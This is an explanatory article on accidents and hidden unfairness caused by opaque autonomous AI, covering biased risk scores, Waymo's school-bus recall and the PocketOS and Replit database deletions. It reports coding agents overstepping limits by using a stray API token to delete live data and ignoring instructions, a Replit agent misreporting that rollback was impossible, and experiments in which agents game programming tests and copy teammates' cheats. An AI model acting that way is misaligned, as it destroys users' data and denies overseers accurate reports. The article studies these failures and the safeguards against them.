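# Accidents and hidden unfairness caused by opaque autonomous AI systems

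## What it means to let an opaque system act

An autonomous AI system carries out a task or makes a decision without a person approving each step. Organisations use such systems to drive cars, edit files on company servers, choose which welfare claims to investigate, sort job applicants and negotiate prices. Often nobody can fully explain why a system produced one output rather than another, which is called opacity. When an opaque system acts, it can cause two kinds of harm. An accident is an unintended, identifiable event in which a system's action causes harm or a serious risk of it. A subtle injustice is unfair treatment that cannot be detected from any single case, and the people affected may never notice it.

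In autumn 2025, driverless cars run by the American company Waymo stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Twelve citations followed, but no collisions occurred, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

That December the AI company Anthropic ran a market in which AI models traded employees' belongings for them. In two trial runs, it secretly gave some of the employees a weaker model. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that those employees got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs.

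A bystander can see a car pass a school bus without comparing it to another car, but a customer can tell that a price is bad only by comparing it with what someone else pays. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that people mostly learn how an employer or a shop treats them through such comparisons, such as seeing which colleagues get promoted or checking prices at another supermarket. Automated decisions make this harder because people don't see the job adverts and offers that others receive. The article contrasts a learned model with an employer who hires only people taller than 1.80 metres. A woman rejected under the height rule knows the rule and can use ordinary statistics to show that it excludes far more women than men. Height here is a proxy, an input that stands in for a characteristic the decision-maker does not use openly or the model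 does not receive. A woman rejected by a learned model knows neither the rule nor who else was placed in her group.

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation". One of their examples is an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care over a year as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients had used less health care than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated their health risk lower. No patient raised the alarm, and the gap was found by scientists running routine statistical checks on a hospital's data. The patients had not known that an algorithm was involved, but knowing would probably not have helped them much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) similarly holds that bank customers who know an AI system made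 a decision would still struggle to find out whether it discriminates.

Human decision-makers are opaque too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a manager who picked applicants because they seemed like "good workers", which could mean almost anything, and who may not know more than that. Statistics are little help if the firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered. An algorithm that scores thousands of people leaves thousands of outputs. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes that anyone who has those outputs can compare groups even while the reasoning stays hidden. A pattern of unfairness may therefore be easier to prove against a machine than against a manager. But a person with a grievance usually has just one of the outputs, while the organisation has them all.

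### How much agency a system has

A software system has agency to the degree that it pursues a goal without instructions on how to reach it and acts on the world without a person in between. Agency in this sense implies neither moral responsibility nor consciousness. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics and ascribes more agency to a system the more of them it has, particularly in combination. It declines to draw a line between agents and non-agents.

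Underspecification is how far a system can accomplish a goal without its designers or operators specifying how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. Goal-directedness is how far the system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning includes making decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, and making predictions over a long horizon.

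Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. The user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant, and in some cases no longer can.

Chan and colleagues attach no numbers to the four characteristics, so any ranking is a matter of judgment, but four common types of system come out roughly like this:

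| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule benefits calculator | None | High if payment is automatic | Very low | None |
| Risk score | Some | Depends on what staff do with it | Moderate | Prediction only |
| Driverless car | High | High | High | The length of a trip |
| Software agent | High | High once it can change things | High | The length of the task, sometimes many hours |

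The benefits calculator illustrates the difference between automation and agency. It takes income, rent and number of children, applies the formula in the regulations and pays out, perhaps without any official reviewing the case. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, which work for long stretches without an operator but only perform the intended task on the intended product. A wrong rule in a calculator can still harm a great many people, but somebody wrote that rule and somebody can find it.

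A risk score is a number that a model gives a person or case. Suppose a city scores 1,000 benefit claims from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that they contain an error, and investigators open every file that scores above a threshold of 80. They open 60 files and find errors in 24. The other 36 are false positives, claims that the system flagged although nothing was wrong. Now suppose that a check of all 1,000 claims would have found 50 errors. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the predicted condition, is then 5 per cent. The city would probably not know this, because 26 of the errors are among the 940 claims it didn't open. Several competing measures of error combine these quantities, and much of the argument about fair risk scores is about which of them to equalise between groups.

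Such a score has some features of agency. The designers chose what to predict and supplied past cases, but the training process worked out how much weight each input gets, so there is some underspecification. Predicting who will fall into debt five years from now also meets the second half of the definition of long-term planning, although the model plans nothing. Directness depends on how the score is used. The impact is direct if a score of 81 stops the payment, and indirect, at least on paper, if a caseworker reads the file and decides. The organisation that uses the software can therefore give it more or less agency, and the developer may have no say.

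A passenger in a driverless car gives a destination, and the software chooses the lane, the speed and when to give way. Engineers cannot write down an answer for every road, so the software has to weigh hazards against each other as it drives, and sometimes it does this badly. Two NHTSA recall reports describe behaviour that presumably no engineer asked for. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping.

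A software agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by running commands, calling services or sending messages. Asked to tidy the sales folder, it might list the files, open a few, move some, delete others and email a summary to the team. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and change things on a computer as well as read them (write access). The products vary widely in how much they involve a person. Some chat assistants do one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Two of the five browser agents gave the user no easy way to intervene until the task was finished, and several business platforms let a new email or a database change start an agent without anyone's involvement.

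*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality is the dimension most clearly missing from the 2023 list, and it matters for accidents because it makes testing harder. A software agent might do invoices in the morning and travel bookings in the afternoon, so a tester would find it much harder to list in advance the situations it will meet than those a driverless car will meet.

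AI systems with more agency can cause accidents in more ways. Agency is less closely linked to subtle injustice, because quite simple systems can produce it too. Chan and colleagues describe "systemic, delayed harms", in which decisions that each look trivial add up to substantial harm. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. A tenant offered a slightly higher rent would have had no particular reason to suspect anything.

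### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* divides what people often treat as a single "black box" problem into three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and complexity of learned models. A remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

Secrecy is the most familiar form of opacity. A company or public body knows how its system works, or could find out, but doesn't tell outsiders. Wachter and colleagues mention two motives, protecting intellectual property and avoiding litigation. Secrecy seems to be normal for software agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They wrote to the developers and allowed four weeks for corrections, but only four developers sent substantive comments. A company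 with an empty entry may still have run tests, but outsiders cannot tell. The remedy is a duty to disclose, or a right for auditors to inspect the system in confidence. Staufer and colleagues think that voluntary reporting has not been enough.

Disclosure does little for a claimant who cannot read code. Burrell points out that writing and reading programs is a specialist skill, so a system can be entirely public and still mean nothing to most of the people it affects. This would be true of the benefits calculator even if all its rules were online. Milano and Prunkl similarly observe that some people can get hold of their own profile and still cannot interpret it. Teaching, a plain-language account of the rules, or an adviser who can read the technical material for the claimant would help.

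Some systems are also opaque to experts. A learned model computes its outputs using a very large number of weights, which training has adjusted to fit past examples and which need not correspond to anything a person would call a reason. Burrell illustrates this with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a figure is an 8 would mention the two loops, but the network combines the brightness values of the pixels without breaking the task into loops and bars. Printing out every weight does not explain the result, and much larger models are even harder to explain.

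Courts face the same difficulty. Wachter and colleagues describe a Hungarian case about discrimination in public housing, in which a complicated system could be divided into separate policies and each policy checked for lawfulness. A complex learned model cannot be divided this way, so other remedies are needed: using a simpler model where the stakes are high, testing the system's behaviour from outside across many cases, or studying what happens inside the model. Chan and colleagues have some hope for the last approach, known as interpretability.

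Software agents can also leave a trace, a stored record of what the system received, produced and did at each step. The trace of the agent that tidied the sales folder would contain the original request, the list of files it read, each delete command and the email it sent. A trace can establish what happened and in what order, but it may not explain why the model deleted one file and kept another. Users also cannot count on having one. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 10 of the 30 products gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another 6 showed only a summary of the reasoning.

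### Whether agency excuses the makers

Some people are understandably uneasy about calling software an "agent". If we say the agent deleted the files, we may overlook the company that sold it and the manager who switched it on. Critics whom Chan and colleagues discuss call AI agency a myth that masks human agency. They argue that describing software in human terms encourages people to forget that somebody built it, and hides the often badly treated workers whose labour it depends on.

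Chan and colleagues share these worries but draw the opposite conclusion. They reply that agency and responsibility are separate questions. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee makes their own decisions. Likewise, the people who build and deploy a system can be responsible for what it does, however much it works out for itself. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. That view implies that every harm comes from a bad instruction or a bug, but a system given an underspecified task can do damage while working much as its makers intended. If people assume from the start that software cannot have agency, they will not recognise when they are handing control to it.

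The reply seems right but incomplete. There is a little evidence that the public doesn't readily shift blame to machines. In a survey about fictional AI robots that Chan and colleagues cite, respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. The employment analogy is less helpful in identifying the employer. Many businesses build their agents on one company's platform, which runs on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls, or can see, what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, so each could truthfully say that someone else was responsible for the decisive part.

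## How a software update led driverless cars to pass school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some children cross the road, and a driver passing the bus may not see them until very late.

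The Waymo cars that drew citations in autumn 2025 broke the second part of this rule, by setting off again too early.

### Two reasonable features

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to two parts of the driving software. One is a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, if a driverless car is sitting in the space a city bus needs to pull out, the feature makes the car move on, as a considerate driver would. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do. Every driverless car needs something like it, because it has to commit to a move before it can know what anyone else will do.

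The courtesy feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed the method of prediction. After that, when a car had slowed or stopped for a school bus's red lights, the software could calculate from the new predictions that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

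The failure occurred only when the new predictions and the old courtesy feature were combined at a stopped school bus, so testing either part alone would probably not have exposed it. Engineers can test a prediction method by comparing its forecasts with what road users did next, and a new method could do better across thousands of ordinary encounters while still making wrong forecasts about a stopped school bus with its lights on. Testing the courtesy feature with the old predictions would have found no fault, because those predictions did not trigger it at school buses.

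A company also cannot test every combination. A system with 30 interacting parts has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each would need testing on different roads and in different weather and traffic. Running the complete software in simulation helps only if one of the simulated scenes has a school bus that stays stopped long enough for the car to start treating itself as an obstruction. The recall report does not describe how Waymo tested the August release.

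Once engineers knew what to look for, Waymo changed the software's order of priority so that clearing the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

A car that waits whenever it is unsure will block traffic, and Waymo was under some pressure to avoid that. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes the company's efforts to make its cars more "confidently assertive", for instance by going round a stopped delivery truck even if that means crossing a double line. The recall report does not link those efforts to the school bus fault, but they illustrate why a programmer would want a car to detect that it is blocking traffic.

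### From the first event to the recall

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known incident on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation. On the same day in Atlanta, a car leaving a side street stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a news report of the Atlanta incident prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

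By then Waymo had noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses, recorded more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo reassured the district in a letter of 5 November. Those five don't necessarily show that the fix failed, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. The rollout only began on 5 November, and Fox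 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places all 19 violations on or before 14 November.

The difference between 19 violations and 12 citations is harder to explain. The district started counting on 19 August, the day before the release and about a month before most cars had it. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any before the August release must have had another cause. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asked whether the problem was old or new (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The answer would determine whether Waymo needs to explain why it had not known about the problem or dealt with it, or how the problem got through validation. There may also have been more than one fault, in which case repairing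 the one in the recall report would have left the rest.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA's defects office, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company agreed to the recall but would not suspend service. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles covered by the 10 December recall filing and had finished updating them three weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing on the road, though it did put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

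### The remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, an empty Waymo car met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was coming the other way and had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed from video. (The NTSB is the federal board that investigates transport accidents. It makes recommendations and cannot order anyone to follow them.)

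The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped correctly and stayed in place, and the software sensibly referred an uncertain decision to a person. The worker, who was there to catch mistakes, gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained why. A later section covers the reasons human reviewers miss things.

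When Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-car companies about their remote workers, Waymo cited a further safeguard, saying that its system can reject the workers' suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, argues that the January incident casts doubt on this. It does, but the safeguard itself may also be flawed, because a car asks for help when its software is unsure, and unsure software has little basis for overruling the answer.

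The senator's report also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Waymo put its average one-way delay within the United States at 150 milliseconds and the bus was standing still. A more serious problem is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in, so outsiders cannot estimate how often workers send cars a wrong answer.

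The incidents continued, and by mid-January the Austin district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB had added another, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

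NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix does not show how well the fix worked. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bot Mutiny based on the filing, notes that the agency kept the total confidential. The periods before and after the fix are also very unequal. About nine weeks passed between the broad deployment of the August software and the end of the fix's rollout, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If the count covers most of that year, a majority of incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds. The problem clearly continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it considerably. The same post quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA's query is a request for answers,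 not a finding, and the NTSB's preliminary account leaves the probable cause open.

### Were these "normal accidents"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of failures like the one in August. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, classifies systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see or understand. It has tight coupling when one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anybody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have an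 accident that nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

The August release fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, though not exactly. A change to one part altered the behaviour of another that nobody had touched, in a setting that neither was designed around. But Perrow mostly had in mind several small failures that combine, such as a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light, and nothing in Waymo's cars had broken. A closer match is the long-standing argument of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, that accidents can arise when every component does what its specification requires.

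Perrow also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that interacts with the rest of the system. The remote worker is a fair example, since without the question to that worker, the car might have waited until the bus left.

Tight coupling fits much less well. Unlike an overheating reactor, a car stopped in front of a school bus could have kept waiting with little consequence beyond some annoyed drivers, and on 12 January there was time to consult somebody in another state. If coupling matters here, it is across the fleet, because every car gets the same release and a single fault can appear in several cities at once. Even that happened over weeks, which gave engineers time to notice the fault and send out a repair.

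The main objection to the theory is that it makes accidents sound more inevitable than they are. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, disputed Perrow's central example in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). About 18 months before the meltdown, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. The warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Hopkins saw this as a fairly ordinary management failure, since a company does not need to foresee every interaction if it passes on its warnings.

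Perrow's theory seems right about the first school bus event, and Hopkins seems right about most of the later ones. The August release could have gone wrong without anyone at Waymo being careless, because there were so many combinations to check. By late November, though, the company had videos, citations and a written request from the school district. Its managers had to decide what to do about a known fault while nobody could be sure that the repair had worked.

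### Why the average can still be good

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's, and four of those five passed while the Waymo car was waiting. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in the United States in a year. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, and the company's safety chief maintained in January that its cars do better than people around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

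Waymo has good evidence on crashes in general. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) is one of the fullest published comparisons. It divides the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA, up to January 2025, by the miles Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, and compares the results with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

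Waymo paid for the study and its own staff carried it out, which is a reason for caution, particularly about the benchmark. The benchmark depends on how the researchers adjust for minor crashes that people never report to the police and for differences in where the cars drive. Serious crashes are also rare, so the 85 per cent figure rests on a small number of events. However, outsiders can check part of the work because NHTSA publishes the crash reports, and the differences are so large that the benchmark would have to be very badly chosen to create them where none existed.

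A driverless fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still fail repeatedly at school buses, as some invented figures show. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet causes 1. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that on those miles the fleet causes 40 crashes per million miles, ten times the human rate. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 400 crashes. The fleet would cause about 100 on ordinary roads and an average of 0.4 on its 10,000 miles near school buses. It would be about 75 per cent safer overall despite being ten times as dangerous around children getting off a bus, because those miles would add so few crashes to the total.

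In the real case, the effect on the average was even smaller, because none of the reported school bus violations led to a collision and so none appear in the crash statistics.

The useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The raw count of 39.3 million is a poor comparison because there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so they pass more buses in total. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses might be ten times worse than that of human drivers, which directly contradicts the company. Settling the disagreement requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo for this number for each vehicle.

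An average also reflects the software that was driving at the time. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school bus problem, and the data in the study by Kusano and colleagues end even earlier. Koopman points out that if the fault was new, those miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. A good record across many releases is still some evidence that the company's next release will be good too. (The section on audits covers how many miles it would take to prove a given level of safety.) But that record is evidence about typical releases, not unusual ones like August's.

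A software fault also affects a whole fleet, unlike a human driver's mistake. Koopman mentions that only about 2 per cent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. A fine sent to Waymo cannot work the same way, because the car that passed the bus drives like thousands of others. A successful repair improves all of them overnight, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do, but if the repair fails, the whole fleet keeps the same fault.

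The cars' good average safety record is a decent argument for keeping them on the road during school hours, since many of the cancelled trips would have gone to human drivers, who crash more and also pass school buses. But there are options between full service and none, which weakens the argument. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using software that tracks the buses to steer the cars away from them. Waymo has accepted similar limits for other faults. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it worked on a remedy for the construction-zone fault, and it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps for the flooding fault.

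## How software agents come to destroy their users' data

A driverless car that is unsure can usually wait, but many commands a software agent runs take effect at once. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on the social network X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

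The incident involved products from three companies, though headlines tended to name only one. PocketOS was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model inside Cursor, a coding tool from a company of the same name. Railway hosted the database.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It encountered a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. But the volume held the production database, which paying customers relied on. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database.

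On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored his newest usable backup, which was three months old, and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

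Tom's Hardware quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab also writes that the customer was running again with all its data. The incident therefore caused a long outage and a lot of manual work, but apparently no permanent loss of records.

The founder and the hosting company disagree about how far the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete storage. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the token-creation process did not make the right choice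 obvious.

Both could be largely right. Apart from a login scheme meant for outside apps, the narrower tokens on Railway's list limit where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains would presumably need access to the production environment, so it might still have been able to delete the storage.

### From a routine task to a lost database

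The accident began with an underspecified goal. Few people who give an agent a task would think to list what it must not delete.

Then the agent ran into a credential problem. A new employee would probably have asked somebody for help, but an agent is built to finish the task, so it is more likely to look for a workaround. Deleting something and starting again can be a sensible fix in a staging environment, which normally holds nothing of value. Abdelwahab interprets the deletion as a step the agent considered reasonable for fixing an unrelated problem.

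The agent also had a much broader permission than its task required. Nobody had given it the token, which was on the machine where it was working. In practice, an agent has the permissions granted by every credential it can find and read, whether or not its operator meant to give it them.

Railway had designed the command that the agent sent to be irreversible. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API, the channel that programs use, happened immediately. People could make this mistake without AI. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway user reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, and losing a production database. A Railway employee replied that the API command is immediate and permanent, as the documentation noted. Yet when Crane reported the PocketOS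 deletion, Railway's chief executive answered that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Finally, the agent acted too fast for anyone to intervene. Someone watching the screen would have had to read the command, realise that the volume was live and stop the agent within seconds. Unlike the school bus incidents, this one fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling well, because there was no slack between the mistake and the loss.

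### Which safeguards would have worked

None of the ordinary safeguards against this kind of loss is specific to AI. Each interrupts the sequence at a different point:

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Permission wider than the task | Railway refuses the command, provided the token covers only domains |
| Confirmation by a person | Speed | Somebody has a chance to notice that the volume is the live one |
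| Delayed deletion | Irreversible command | Crane cancels the deletion the same afternoon |
| Separate backups | Irreversible command | The database still goes, but a recent copy replaces it |

Delayed deletion seems to give the most protection for the effort. Narrow credentials only work if somebody foresees how each token might be used, but a delay works whatever caused the mistake. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. However, a delay cannot recall an email or a payment, and it offers little protection if the same token can also permanently delete the data before the delay ends.

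Separate backups limit the damage but don't prevent the deletion. Crane objects that a backup in the same volume as the original is hardly a backup, since one command removes both. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a data-centre failure, and that the agent's command had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. The recovered database presumably came from one of these sources, though he doesn't say which. PocketOS still had to work from three-month-old data over the weekend, because neither it nor, at first, Railway could say whether a newer copy was recoverable. In a later forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer described adding separate backups after reading Crane's post.

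A confirmation step that requires typing the word DELETE slows down a person in a hurry, but an agent can type it too. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a human. That would have helped here, although people who must approve dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them. This problem is covered in the section on human review.

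PocketOS had one more safeguard, written instructions. Crane had put explicit safety rules into the project's settings, and Cursor supplied its own. The rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the wording doesn't cover the deletion, although Crane presents it as a plain violation of the rules. Any sensible employee would have understood that the rule was meant to prevent such deletions too. But it is hard to write a rule that names every destructive command in advance, and a rule in a prompt can't block a command that the agent sends anyway. Crane concludes that the systems that carry out the commands have to enforce the limits. That seems right, and Railway's change to its API follows the same principle.

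Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out. He had told it to make no more changes to the code. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback (restoring an earlier version) and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation addresses a weakness that also existed at PocketOS, where an agent doing development work had access to live data. The data was recovered in both cases.

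### What an agent's apology is worth

Both agents produced confessions. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this reply as the agent's statement "on the record". According to Tom's Hardware, the Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated its error 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes.

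These statements are poor evidence of the cause. A language model writes its answer from the text in the conversation, which by then includes the rules, the delete command, the news of the data loss and an angry question. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that text. A different model, given the same conversation and asked to answer in the first person, could well produce a similar confession for a command it never sent. The original model has no reliable way to examine the earlier calculations that led to the command. It learned from people's writing, and a person might write "panicked" after such a mistake.

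The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In his next post, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin said that the rollback had worked. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. A user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

Parts of a confession can be useful leads. If the PocketOS agent writes that it never read Railway's documentation, an investigator can check its trace for a step where it opened the page. The claim that it "guessed" is much harder to check. Futurism made a similar criticism of Crane's account, which relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. But Railway confirms the token, the command and the missing delay, none of which depend on that diagnosis. Later sections cover how to reconstruct accidents from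 traces and how far to trust a model's stated reasons.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Changing one condition at a time is a more reliable way to find out why agents break a rule. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in writing before each one began. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. They concern cheating on programming tests, which is much less serious than deleting a database, but the agents likewise faced an obstacle and a written rule about how to deal with it.

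Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions told the agent not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat, for instance, by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

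The gap between 4 and 94 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents in those teams produced the cheats themselves. Some problems are presumably easier to cheat on, and an agent with a cheating teammate was more likely to be working on one of those. A later experiment avoids this, because Vaid chose what the file contained. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent for the model used in most of the study, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

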